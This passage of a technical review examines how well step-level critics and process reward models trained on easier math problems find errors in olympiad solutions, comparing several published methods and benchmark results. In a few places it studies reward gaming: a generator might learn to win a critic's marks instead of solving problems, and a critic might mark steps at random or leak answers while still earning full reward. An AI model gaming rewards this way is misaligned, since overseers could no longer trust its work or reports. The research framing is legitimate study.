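A better candidate is that rollout labels measure the chance of reaching a correct answer from a step, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues distinguish from whether the step itself is correct. The two nearly coincide on easy problems, but on an olympiad problem, even a correct first step may rarely lead to a correct answer. If continuations from a correct step succeed 30% of the time, all 8 fail and the step is labeled "wrong" in 6% of cases ($0.7^8$). If they succeed 5% of the time, this happens in 66% of cases ($0.95^8$).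 A critic trained on these labels should therefore raise many false alarms on hard problems, and this one did. The share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 91% on GSM8K to 54% on Omni-MATH, while the share accepted by the critic trained on judge labels fell from 99% to 95%.

The Math-Shepherd critic doesn't fit that pattern. It still passed 95% of sound Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of first errors, because it flagged almost nothing as wrong. Rollout labels can evidently fail in more than one way, and nobody has fully explained which failure to expect.

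The comparison with judge labels is also uneven, because the judge was ten times the size of the model being trained and its labels passed on some of a stronger model's mathematics. Human labels have a similar advantage. The experiment therefore shows that better step labels transfer better, but it doesn't rule out getting good labels from final answers. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions where rollouts and the judge agreed on the error's location, about 40% of the data was enough to match the results from judge labels. A PRM of the same size, trained on a larger set filtered this way, scored 82.4 on GSM8K and 66.3 on Omni-MATH, so it kept about 80% of its GSM8K score on the harder problems.

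More informative labels on familiar problems can also help. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started from the same base model and PRM800K solutions. They had a reasoning model sort the steps that people had marked wrong into mathematical errors and inconsistencies with earlier steps, then trained their PRM to predict these error types before scoring each step. Compared with the plain PRM800K critic, F1 rose by 5.9 points on GSM8K and by 12.3 on Omni-MATH, the hardest subset, which improved the most even though the training problems were no harder.

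A PRM with a low F1 can still be useful for picking answers. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used their PRMs to choose among 8 solutions on seven benchmarks, the order reversed. The PRM trained on the new rollout labels came first, with an average of 65.9%, and the one trained on human marks came third of four, with 64.9%. The margins are tiny and majority voting beat them all at 66.2%, but the reversal is a reason not to treat ProcessBench as a general measure of a critic's worth.

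### Harder mathematics, or a different test?

Models with no critic training also score lower on the olympiad subsets, so narrow training can't be the whole cause. Among the larger open models that Zheng and colleagues prompted, Qwen2.5-Math-72B kept 0.48 of its GSM8K score, Llama-3.3-70B kept 0.52, and QwQ-32B-Preview kept 0.70. Math-Shepherd kept 0.50, which is within their range. Only RLHFlow and Skywork fell much further than the models without critic training.

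Those open models got eight votes per solution, while the PRMs got one pass. The extra votes matter a lot for QwQ. Its score fell from 70.9 on GSM8K to 34.6 on Omni-MATH with a single greedy answer, and from 88.0 to 61.3 with eight votes. The size of a critic's drop therefore depends partly on how much computing it gets at test time.

Several other things change between the subsets besides the mathematics:

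- **Skywork's threshold.** Its PRM gives each step a number, and Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K. Choosing the best cut-off for each subset raises its Omni-MATH score from 21.0 to 23.1. That recovers 2 of the 50 points it lost.
- **The generators.** Of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions, 96 came from four models that wrote none of the olympiad ones. If weaker models make cruder mistakes, GSM8K is easier for that reason as well. The data name the generator of each solution, so anyone could rescore GSM8K without those four, but the published tables don't.
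- **Length.** If Skywork had the same chance of a false alarm at every step as on GSM8K, the longer Omni-MATH solutions would cut its pass rate on sound work from 83% to about 76%. It actually fell to 42%.
- **The labels in the benchmark.** The first three annotators all agreed on 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Some of the "right" locations must be debatable.

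Noisy benchmark labels can't explain the worst scores, since o1-mini reached 82.4 on the same Omni-MATH labels, but they could account for a good part of the points the best critics still lose. Right final answers, which are far more common among the flawed olympiad solutions and might lead a critic to accept them, make little difference on Omni-MATH. The PRM800K critic located 28.2% of the errors in flawed solutions with right answers and 29.8% in flawed solutions overall.

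There is less evidence about the effect of the generators than about any other confound. The other confounds can't explain a fall as large as Skywork's or RLHFlow's, but ProcessBench can't show how much of the 24- to 26-point drop for GPT-4o and the PRM800K critic comes from the mathematics itself.

### Recent models reject flawed solutions but sometimes miss the step

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer reasoning models with eight votes each: OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview. The paper defines F1 differently from ProcessBench, but its figures can be converted. After conversion, all three models score 91 to 92 on GSM8K and 79 to 80 on Omni-MATH. ProcessBench barely distinguishes them, with averages over its four subsets between 85.8 and 86.4, slightly below o1-mini's 87.9 from a year earlier.

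Unlike the original results, those of Wu and colleagues also show how often a critic rejected a flawed solution for *any* reason. For gpt-oss-120b the counts work out as follows:

| gpt-oss-120b | GSM8K | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions rejected | 98% | 99% |
| First error located exactly | 87% | 76% |
| Sound solutions passed | 98% | 83% |

The critic rejected 754 of the 759 flawed olympiad solutions, so its true negative rate did not fall. It did get worse at identifying the exact step where the error occurred and at accepting sound solutions. Nearly half of the misplaced flags (79 of 174) were only one step off, where annotators may well have disagreed. The prompt told the critic to demand a solid logical basis for every step, so it may have rejected some of the 41 sound solutions because of gaps that the annotators let through. It may also be too suspicious of difficult mathematics.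 The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

Supplying a reference answer didn't improve gpt-oss-120b's overall accuracy on Omni-MATH (76.9% with the answer, 78.0% without), so not knowing the answer probably no longer limits its accuracy there.

Wu and colleagues call ProcessBench saturated for detecting that an error exists. They attribute this to the models that generated its solutions, which don't reason at length before answering and so make fairly elementary mistakes. Frontier researchers have largely stopped using it. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, lists ProcessBench scores for o1-mini and several small PRMs but leaves them blank for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, skipped ProcessBench because its solutions are too short. They used Hard2Verify, which consists largely of olympiad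 proofs, and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 at judging individual steps while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. ProcessBench scores are also a poor guide to performance on that harder material. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, report that a 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

ProcessBench still separates small trained critics, and some of them no longer score lower on olympiad problems than on GSM8K. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter critic that writes out an analysis of each step scores 74.7 on GSM8K and 75.3 on Omni-MATH. GenPRM-7B, an earlier generative PRM, scores 73.7 and 73.8, so both keep 100% of their GSM8K score. However, the 14-billion-parameter critic located only 62% of first errors on GSM8K, compared with 73% on Omni-MATH, so its score holds up partly because it does unusually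 poorly on grade-school problems. Its Omni-MATH score is still more than three times Math-Shepherd's, which shows that small trained critics don't have to collapse on olympiad problems.

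## Can critics trained on MATH alone find errors in olympiad solutions?

At least one critic trained only on solutions to MATH problems can find errors in olympiad solutions. DeepCritic, a 7-billion-parameter model, located the first error in 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, up from 15% before its critic training. Its first-error F1 rose as much on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K, but it also raised more false alarms on correct olympiad solutions.

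DeepCritic was trained on human labels of individual steps, however, so it isn't an outcome-trained critic. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also trained a second version, partly on rollout labels. Two other critics used only MATH problems: ThinkPRM (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Process Reward Models That Think*) and GenPRM (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *GenPRM*).

| Critic | Base model | Source of the step labels | Writer of the training critiques |
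|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic, PRM800K form | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | People | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then the critic itself |
| DeepCritic, rollout form | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | People, then final answers | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then the critic itself |
| ThinkPRM | R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B, 7B, 14B) or QwQ-32B-Preview | People | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| GenPRM | R1-Distill (1.5B, 7B, 32B) | Final answers, cross-checked by a model | QwQ-32B |

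The R1-Distill models are small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning generated by its much larger model R1. Unlike Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they reason at length before answering.

### The training steps

ThinkPRM uses the simplest training method. Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview critique solutions from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people labeled the steps of each solution, and kept only the critiques that matched the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which use about 1% of the labels in PRM800K, and fine-tuned each base model on them. Fine-tuning the largest model took four and a half hours on one GPU.

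DeepCritic's training has two stages:

1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiques each step of a PRM800K solution. It then critiques the step again, either by a different method or by looking for faults in its first critique. Yang and colleagues kept the solutions whose second verdicts all matched the human marks, merged each pair of critiques into one, and fine-tuned the 7B model on about 4,500 of the results.
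2. The critic practises on 40,700 more PRM800K solutions by reinforcement learning. It earns 1 for naming the first wrong step, or for correctly reporting that there is none, and 0 otherwise.

The reward in stage 2 depends on the location of the error, so DeepCritic trains directly on the skill that ProcessBench measures.

GenPRM uses no human marks:

1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes up to 2,048 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. Problems that never produce both a right and a wrong answer drop out.
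2. A second model runs 32 to 128 rollouts from each step $t$, with the most on the problems where right answers are rarest, to estimate the success rate $\hat{q}_t$.
3. A step counts as right if it preserves at least 80% of the success rate before it: $\hat{q}_t / \hat{q}_{t-1} \geq 0.8$. Zhao and colleagues call this *relative progress estimation*.
4. QwQ-32B writes an analysis of each step and a short Python program to check it. It sees the program's output before giving its verdict.
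5. A solution stays in the training set only if a model's verdicts agree with the rollout labels on every step. This removes about half of the solutions and leaves 23,000 for fine-tuning.

The ratio in step 3 is a sensible way to handle the problem with rollout labels on hard problems. Suppose a mistake cuts the success rate from 90% to 30%. Some continuations still recover, so a label based only on whether any continuation succeeded would mark the mistake as right. The ratio is 1/3, which marks it as wrong. If a sound step on a hard problem leaves the success rate unchanged at 5%, the ratio is 1 and the step passes.

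The estimate gets noisy when successes are rare, though. At a 5% success rate, with 128 continuations each before and after the step, the estimated ratio for a step that doesn't change the chance of success would fall below 0.8 about a third of the time. The cross-check in step 5 probably removes many of the resulting bad labels.

### Does the gain shrink on harder problems?

Yang and colleagues tested DeepCritic and its base model with the same prompt and one critique per solution, so their before-and-after comparison is the cleanest. The scores are first-error F1.

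| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no critic training | 42.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 | 25.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 4,500 critiques | 59.2 | 61.2 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on PRM800K | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.9 | 57.2 |
| Total gain over base | 31.1 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 31.3 |

With eight votes per solution, DeepCritic gained about as much over the base model on Omni-MATH (29.6 points) as on GSM8K (29.0). It still scores 17 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but so did the base model. The PRM800K classifier, which learned from the same dataset without writing critiques, gained 32 points on Omni-MATH and 41 on GSM8K.

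(The gain on MATH may be a little flattering, because Yang and colleagues don't mention removing PRM800K problems that also appear in ProcessBench, as Zheng and colleagues did. This shouldn't affect the olympiad subsets.)

The two accuracies behind the F1 scores are less encouraging:

| Subset | First error located, before → after | Sound solutions passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.0 → 60.9 | 82.4 → 94.3 |
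| MATH | 23.2 → 64.3 | 86.0 → 84.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.0 → 52.3 | 86.4 → 72.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 15.4 → 48.0 | 80.9 → 71.0 |

On grade-school problems, training improved DeepCritic's accuracy on both flawed and sound solutions. On olympiad problems, it found far more errors but wrongly flagged 27–29% of the sound solutions, up from 14–19% before training. This increase barely shows in F1 because the base model's very poor accuracy on flawed solutions had kept its F1 low. The plain mean of the two accuracies rose 22 points on GSM8K but only 11 on Omni-MATH.

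Neither average is obviously the right one, but the separate accuracies show that the improvement in locating errors fully carried over to olympiad problems, while the improvement in recognizing correct work did not fully carry over. Indiscriminate flagging can't explain the improvement in locating errors, because a random flag seldom lands on the right step. But the shortfall in recognizing correct work would matter a lot to a user whose generator is mostly right.

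GenPRM-7B's gain over its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, seems to grow with difficulty. When Yang and colleagues prompted the base model as a critic, it scored 71.9 on GSM8K, 69.9 on MATH, 56.4 on OlympiadBench and 46.8 on Omni-MATH, an average of 61.3. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 75.2 for GenPRM-7B. In the GPRM comparison, GenPRM-7B scored about 74 on both GSM8K and Omni-MATH, which would be gains of about 2 points on GSM8K and 27 on Omni-MATH.

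These figures come from three teams, with different prompts, so I wouldn't trust the exact sizes.

 

Prompting differences alone would have to be very large to reverse the order, though.

### How much of the gain is skill at finding errors?

Some of it is just learning to finish the job. Khalifa and colleagues compared models before and after ThinkPRM training on the two olympiad subsets, and counted the outputs with no usable verdict:

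| Base model | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | No usable verdict, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 5.4 → 75.7 | 55% → 2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 45.7 → 74.0 | 21% → 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 67.8 → 85.7 | 19% → 2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 55.5 → 73.2 | 11% → 8% |

The critic only had to judge whether the whole solution was correct, and these scores appear to be the usual statistical F1 for identifying correct solutions. A coin toss would score 32.5 by that measure on Omni-MATH, where 241 of the 1,000 solutions are correct, which is close to the 32.7 Khalifa and colleagues list for random guessing. Because these scores are not first-error F1, they can't be ranked with DeepCritic's or GenPRM's.

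One of the untrained 14B model's failures shows what the training fixed. The problem was to evaluate the continued fraction $1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + \dots)))$. The model correctly found a multiplication error in step 6 of the solution. But it then tried to solve the problem itself, got $\sqrt{2}$ by algebra and about 2.414 by a faulty numerical check, repeatedly tried to reconcile the two values, and never gave a verdict.

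A better prompt achieves part of the gain without training. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained models to give the index of the first wrong step before answering yes or no, the 14B model's Omni-MATH score rose from 67.8 to 76.6 and QwQ-32B-Preview's from 55.5 to 69.0. Compared with these higher scores, ThinkPRM training added 9 points for the 14B model and 4 for QwQ-32B-Preview, instead of 18 for each. Base scores also depend on the test. On *PRMBench* (2025), another benchmark of step errors, the untrained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B flagged only about 1% of the wrong steps.

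This may explain why the gains persist on olympiad problems. A thousand critiques of MATH solutions can teach a critic a checking procedure that works at every difficulty, even though they can't teach it much olympiad mathematics. The GSM8K critics probably learned such a procedure in training too.

GenPRM's results fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues trained a version on the same data without the written analysis, so it only answered "Yes" or "No" for each step. It averaged 60.0 on ProcessBench, about the same as the untrained base model with a prompt that let it reason. Running code mattered much less than writing the analysis. With eight votes, GenPRM-7B scored 79.3 using its written analysis alone and 80.5 when it also ran code.

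DeepCritic must have learned more than a procedure, and more than how to imitate a larger model's critiques. Its reinforcement learning began after the model had already learned the format, and added 14.8 points on GSM8K and 14.2 on Omni-MATH with no new critiques from a larger model. The finished critic also beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that wrote its first critiques, by 57.2 to 43.1 on Omni-MATH.

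GenPRM never outscored its teacher, QwQ-32B, which averaged 83.7 on ProcessBench compared with 77.6 for a GenPRM of the same size. So GenPRM's ability to find errors in olympiad solutions could come largely from copying QwQ-32B, which was trained on much more than MATH.

### Replacing the human marks

Yang and colleagues trained a second version of DeepCritic by repeating the reinforcement learning on 14,200 solutions with labels from rollouts. It scored 70.7 on GSM8K, 65.9 on MATH, 57.6 on OlympiadBench and 53.5 on Omni-MATH. These scores are 3 to 7 points below those of the version that used human labels throughout. The gain over the base model was again about the same on GSM8K (27.8 points) as on Omni-MATH (27.6). The second version accepted only 64% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 71% for the other.

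This seems to support using labels that come from final answers, but with two limitations. The second form started from the same 4,500 critiques, filtered using human marks, so the rollout labels account for only 11.5 of the points it gained on GSM8K and 10.5 of those on Omni-MATH. Its practice problems also came from GSM8K, MATH and olympiads, so it doesn't test transfer from MATH alone.

The olympiad problems in that set were probably not very hard. Yang and colleagues kept a flawed solution only if more than half of the continuations from each step before the error succeeded and none from the error onwards did. This rule makes the labels cleaner, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the continuations, so problems that model rarely solves would seldom pass.

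GenPRM is closer to the case of interest because it uses MATH problems and no human labels. Replacing its relative progress estimation with a simpler rule, which counts a step as correct if any continuation from it succeeds, lowered average F1 only from 75.2 to 73.2. Some of that 2-point difference may come from picking the best of several thresholds, since Zhao and colleagues compared them on ProcessBench itself and a threshold of 1.0 did worse than the simpler rule.

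Khalifa and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they stopped using the step marks. They filtered critiques only by whether the verdict on the last step matched the outcome label. This kept 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 when they used human step marks, but the resulting critic was substantially worse at guiding a solver's search. They ran this comparison on MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, so it doesn't show whether the disadvantage grows with problem difficulty.

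### A 7B critic and a 72B generator

Yang and colleagues also had DeepCritic judge solutions from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a generator ten times its size. The generator then revised the solutions DeepCritic rejected. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 77% to 82% with DeepCritic's critiques but fell to 76.2% with critiques from the untrained 7B model. On 60 AIME problems, the generator's correct answers rose from 7 to 9 with DeepCritic and to 8 with the untrained model.

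The MATH improvement may come partly from DeepCritic solving the problems itself. Yang and colleagues set aside their results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B because it often put the right answer in its critique, where the generator could copy it. In the paper's case study, on the remainder when $2^8$ is divided by 5, DeepCritic also works out the correct answer, 1, and states it in its critique.

More worryingly, the same critique accepted a false general claim. The solution claims that multiplying the remainders of $2^n$ and $2^{n+1}$ gives the remainder of $2^{n+2}$, which fails at $n = 0$, since $1 \times 2$ is not 4. DeepCritic checked the arithmetic of four products, only one of which fits the rule, and called the pattern correct. It flagged the next step instead. Missing this kind of error is a weakness in a critic of olympiad solutions, which rely heavily on general claims.

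### "Trained on MATH" describes only the last stage

All of these critics had been exposed to harder mathematics before their critic training began. The Harvard-MIT tournament, which supplied over half of Omni-MATH, posts its past problems and solutions online, as do other contests. A model pretrained on a large part of the web was very probably trained on many of them. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had further exposure because it was made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's worked reasoning. Alibaba hasn't released the pretraining data for its Qwen models, so outsiders can't check which problems are in it.

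One way pretraining could help a critic is by letting it memorize the answer to a problem and reject any solution that ends differently. But the answer wouldn't identify the wrong step, and official solutions online don't mark the errors in ProcessBench's flawed solutions, which were written by models. Memorized answers alone therefore can't produce a high first-error F1, though they could help a critic decide whether to keep looking for an error.

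The other, probably more important way is that the model learned olympiad techniques from the material. Comparing a critic with its base model doesn't remove this effect, because the base model may have the knowledge but not use it until after critic training.

The base model can't have memorized answers to problems published after its release, but it may have learned the techniques they require. Half of the AIME problems in the DeepCritic test date from 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5, but they still use techniques that appear in decades of published solutions. A critic judging work on a research problem may have no such material to draw on, so transfer from MATH to olympiads could overstate how well the same training would work on research problems.

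## Do critics trained by reinforcement learning keep their gains on harder problems?

Critics trained by reinforcement learning mostly keep their gains on harder problems. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter critic without any step labels, and its first-error F1 rose by about 20 points on GSM8K and 17 on the olympiad subsets of ProcessBench. *RL Tango* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic whose gain on harder problems was either about the same as on easy ones or half as large, depending on which measurement of an untrained model is used as the baseline. But both critics were trained on problem sets that include olympiad problems, so neither result shows that labels on easy problems would have been enough.

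DeepCritic's reinforcement learning rewarded it for identifying the first wrong step. RL Tango's critic was rewarded only for a correct overall verdict in the right format. RefCritic was also rewarded for feedback that helped the generator fix its solution.

### Training the critic and the generator in turns

RL Tango comes from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Its generator is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its critic is Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. Training goes like this:

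1. The generator learns to write solutions in separate, tagged steps by imitating a larger Llama model. The critic skips this stage and gets 40 warm-up rounds of reinforcement learning instead.
2. The generator writes five solutions to each problem. The critic comments on every step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then gives an overall verdict.
3. The generator earns 1 for a right final answer. If the solution has $K$ steps, it also earns $+1/K$ for each step the critic marks correct and $-1/K$ for each step it marks incorrect.
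4. After three updates to the generator, the critic gets one update. It earns 1 if its verdict matches the outcome label, plus up to 0.8 for following the format.

The critic's step marks carry little weight in the generator's training. Under the main algorithm, the weight starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, to reduce the risk that the generator learns to get good marks from the critic instead of solving the problem.

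The format rule requires a comment and a mark for every step, but nothing checks whether the marks are right. A critic could mark the steps at random and still get the full reward if its verdict was correct. The hope is that training will favor checking each step properly because doing so makes the verdict more accurate.

In early training most of the generator's solutions were wrong, and the critic quickly collapsed into always answering "incorrect". The researchers fixed this by giving each kind of solution its own weight. If $n_+$ is the number of correct solutions in recent batches and $n_-$ the number of incorrect ones, the weights are

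$$s_+ \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_+}}, \qquad s_- \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_-}}$$

The weights reduce the imbalance between correct and incorrect solutions but don't remove it. If 20 of 100 solutions are correct, for example, each correct one counts twice as much as each incorrect one, so the correct solutions together carry a third of the total weight instead of a fifth.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, compared remedies for the same problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve and critique together, then measured its verdict accuracy on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Accuracy was 74.9% after training on randomly sampled solutions, 77.4% with full reweighting of right and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to their frequency, and 78.6% when they kept one right and one wrong solution per problem.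 Their model never collapsed, even without a remedy, perhaps because it had first learned from 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5.

### Did Tango's gain shrink?

*RL Tango* gives no ProcessBench score for the critic's base model. The nearest substitute is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model after general instruction training. It has two published scores, one from Zheng and colleagues, who took eight votes per solution, and one from the DeepCritic experiments, which used a single critique.

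| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tango's critic | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eight votes | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Gain over eight votes | 16.6 | 11.6 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one critique | 42.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 | 25.9 |
| Gain over one critique | 10.2 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 10.4 |

Tango's critic gains about half as much on olympiad problems as on GSM8K when the baseline is a vote over eight critiques, and about the same on both when the baseline is a single critique. The single-critique comparison is probably fairer, since Tango's critic also seems to have had only one attempt per solution. But the prompts differ and neither baseline is the critic's true starting point, so I wouldn't put much weight on either set of gains.

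In absolute terms the scores are modest. The PRM800K classifier, which is the same size, beats Tango's critic on all four subsets.

Tango's critic compares more favorably with a classifier trained on outcome labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter reward model that averages 44.9 on ProcessBench, close to the 43.9 of Tango's critic. The reward model's score falls from 68.9 on GSM8K to 28.3 on Omni-MATH, so it keeps 41% of its GSM8K score, compared with 68% for Tango's critic. The base models differ, and the reward model used the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K, which inflates its GSM8K score. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that writing out a critique helps most on harder problems.

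### A right verdict for the wrong reason

An example printed in *RL Tango* shows what the reward leaves unchecked. The problem asks for how many integers $n$ the expression

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n^2) - (\log n)^2}{\log n - 3}}$$

is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. Write $x$ for $\log n$. The fraction becomes $x(2-x)/(x-3)$, which is zero or positive only when $x = 0$ or $2 \leq x < 3$. So $n$ is 1 or any integer from 100 to 999, which makes 901 integers.

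The generator's answer was 1,000. Its first real mistake is in step 12 of 17, where it divides a positive number by a negative number and treats the result as positive.

The critic returned "incorrect", which earns the full reward for the verdict. But the first step it flagged was step 11, which only lists the intervals to examine. It objected that an integer can't lie between 0 and 1, but the intervals were ranges of $\log n$, not $n$. It then rejected step 12 for the same mistaken reason and never mentioned the sign. It caught two sign errors in later steps, but its own final count left out both $n = 1$ and $n = 100$.

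This critique would get no credit on ProcessBench. One example can't show how often this happens, but with an F1 of 36.3 on Omni-MATH, the critic must either do this fairly often or miss the errors altogether.

### A task with known step labels

The researchers had no step labels for their mathematics data, so they couldn't track the critic's step-level accuracy during training. They switched to the last-letter task that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues also used, where a program can compute the correct letter at every step. Both models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters each. The researchers trained them on lists of 2 to 10 words and tested them on lists of 2 to 12.

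The critic's F1 on individual steps rose steadily along with its F1 on verdicts, though it was rewarded for correctness only on its verdicts. So rewarding correct verdicts can also teach a model to judge steps, at least in this setup. When the researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, the critic's scores soon levelled off. They attributed this to a lack of new training material, since a frozen generator keeps making the same kinds of mistakes.

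Later results partly support this. In *$V_1$* (2026), a coding model that practised judging its own current solutions did better on every benchmark tested than one that judged solutions collected before training. But Yang, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only as a critic did better when it trained on a fixed set of solutions, and that fresh solutions helped only when the model was also learning to solve problems. Nobody has shown that training on solutions from a changing generator helps more on hard mathematics than on easy mathematics.

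The letter task is also easier for the critic than olympiad problems. One wrong letter almost always makes the whole answer wrong, so the outcome label shows whether the steps are correct more reliably than it does in mathematics. And a list of 12 words is barely harder than a list of 10.

### RefCritic's two rewards

In the first experiment in RefCritic, Tang, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On solutions to AIME 2025 problems, verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the generator revised its solutions using the critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

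(If only 14.4% of the solutions were right, rejecting everything would have scored 85.6%.)

The fine-tuned critic averaged fewer than 500 tokens per critique, and it often reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning. Its advice was vague. So the researchers continued with reinforcement learning and a reward in two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda R_{\text{revision}}$$

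The first part is the usual reward of 1 for a correct verdict. For the second, the generator uses the critique to write eight revised solutions, and $R_{\text{revision}}$ is the share that reach the right answer. It counts only when the original solution was wrong and the critic marked it wrong. Because sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, $\lambda$ was 0 for the first 600 training steps and 1 for the last 300.

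Both parts of the reward require only final answers. The second encourages the critic to find the actual error, because a critique that points to the wrong step is less likely to help the generator repair its solution. However, a critic can also help by hinting at the answer. The prompt forbids such hints, and the researchers removed critiques with leaked answers from the fine-tuning data, but the reward doesn't penalize hints.

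The revision reward improved revisions. With the same amount of training, the generator's accuracy on AIME 2025 after revision was 21.2% when the last stage used both the verdict and revision rewards, and 19.6% when it used only the verdict reward.

During reinforcement learning, critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for the Qwen version, and from 3,000 to 8,000 for a second version built on the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Tang, Xiang and colleagues think this extra detail makes step-level criticism possible. That seems plausible, because an Omni-MATH solution has about nine steps and a 500-token critique has fewer than 60 tokens for each.

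### How much of the gain survives

| Base model | | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad subsets, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | before → after | 61.7 → 81.9 | 52.6 → 71.2 | 42.2 → 59.4 |
| | gain | 20.2 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | before → after | 75.9 → 86.3 | 76.2 → 82.0 | 61.6 → 70.0 |
| | gain | 10.4 | 5.8 | 8.4 |

These are first-error F1 scores. The last column averages OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH because the paper appears to swap their headings, at least in the rows it copied from other work.

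The Qwen version's gain on olympiad problems is 85% of its gain on GSM8K, and the R1 version's is 80%. Both transfer well if transfer is defined as gain over the base model.

The gains on harder problems look weaker as a share of the room for improvement. The Qwen version closed 53% of the gap to a perfect score on GSM8K but only 30% on the olympiad subsets, and the R1 version closed 43% and 22%. A model that already scores 76 on GSM8K can gain only about 24 points there, so comparing gains in points slightly favors the harder subsets.

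Tang, Xiang and colleagues publish F1 but not the separate accuracies on flawed and sound solutions. DeepCritic's steady F1 gains hid a rise in false alarms on sound olympiad solutions, and the same could be true here. They also give no ProcessBench scores for the critics after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, so some of the 20 points may come from imitating the 32-billion-parameter model.

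General practice at mathematics probably doesn't explain the gains, and models seem to need practice at judging solutions to get better at it. *LeanPRM* (2026) includes a control, a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded only for solving problems. Its accuracy on the kind of problems it trained on rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. As a critic, it stayed within a point of the untrained model on the paper's benchmark and did worse on every outside benchmark.

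### Stronger generators

Tang, Xiang and colleagues also used the R1 version to filter AIME 2025 solutions from larger models. They discarded the solutions the critic judged wrong and took a majority vote over the rest. With 32 samples from QwQ, this filtering raised accuracy by 1.5 points over a plain majority vote, while letting QwQ filter its own solutions raised it by about 0.4 points. Results were similar for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

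The critic helps, but only a little. For its own 14-billion-parameter base model, filtering 64 samples added 6.1 points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a difference of 1.5 points is less than half a problem. The researchers averaged over 1,000 random draws from a pool of solutions, which removes most of the luck in sampling but doesn't make the 30 problems representative of olympiad mathematics.

### What these critics practised on

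RL Tango used 455,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection that ranges from grade-school exercises to olympiad problems. RefCritic used about 120,000 problems from a later version of the collection, after removing proofs, multiple-choice questions and unsolvable problems.

RefCritic also removed every problem that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved on all eight attempts or on none. This probably took out most of the grade-school material, because a model that solves a problem 99% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it on all eight attempts, and modern reasoning models solve most GSM8K problems about that reliably. So the typical training problem was probably closer to a competition problem than to a word problem, and GSM8K may be the subset that required more transfer.

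The gains that remain on harder problems show that verdict rewards can produce a critic that works on olympiad problems when the training set contains such problems. They therefore provide little evidence about critics trained only on labels from easy problems.

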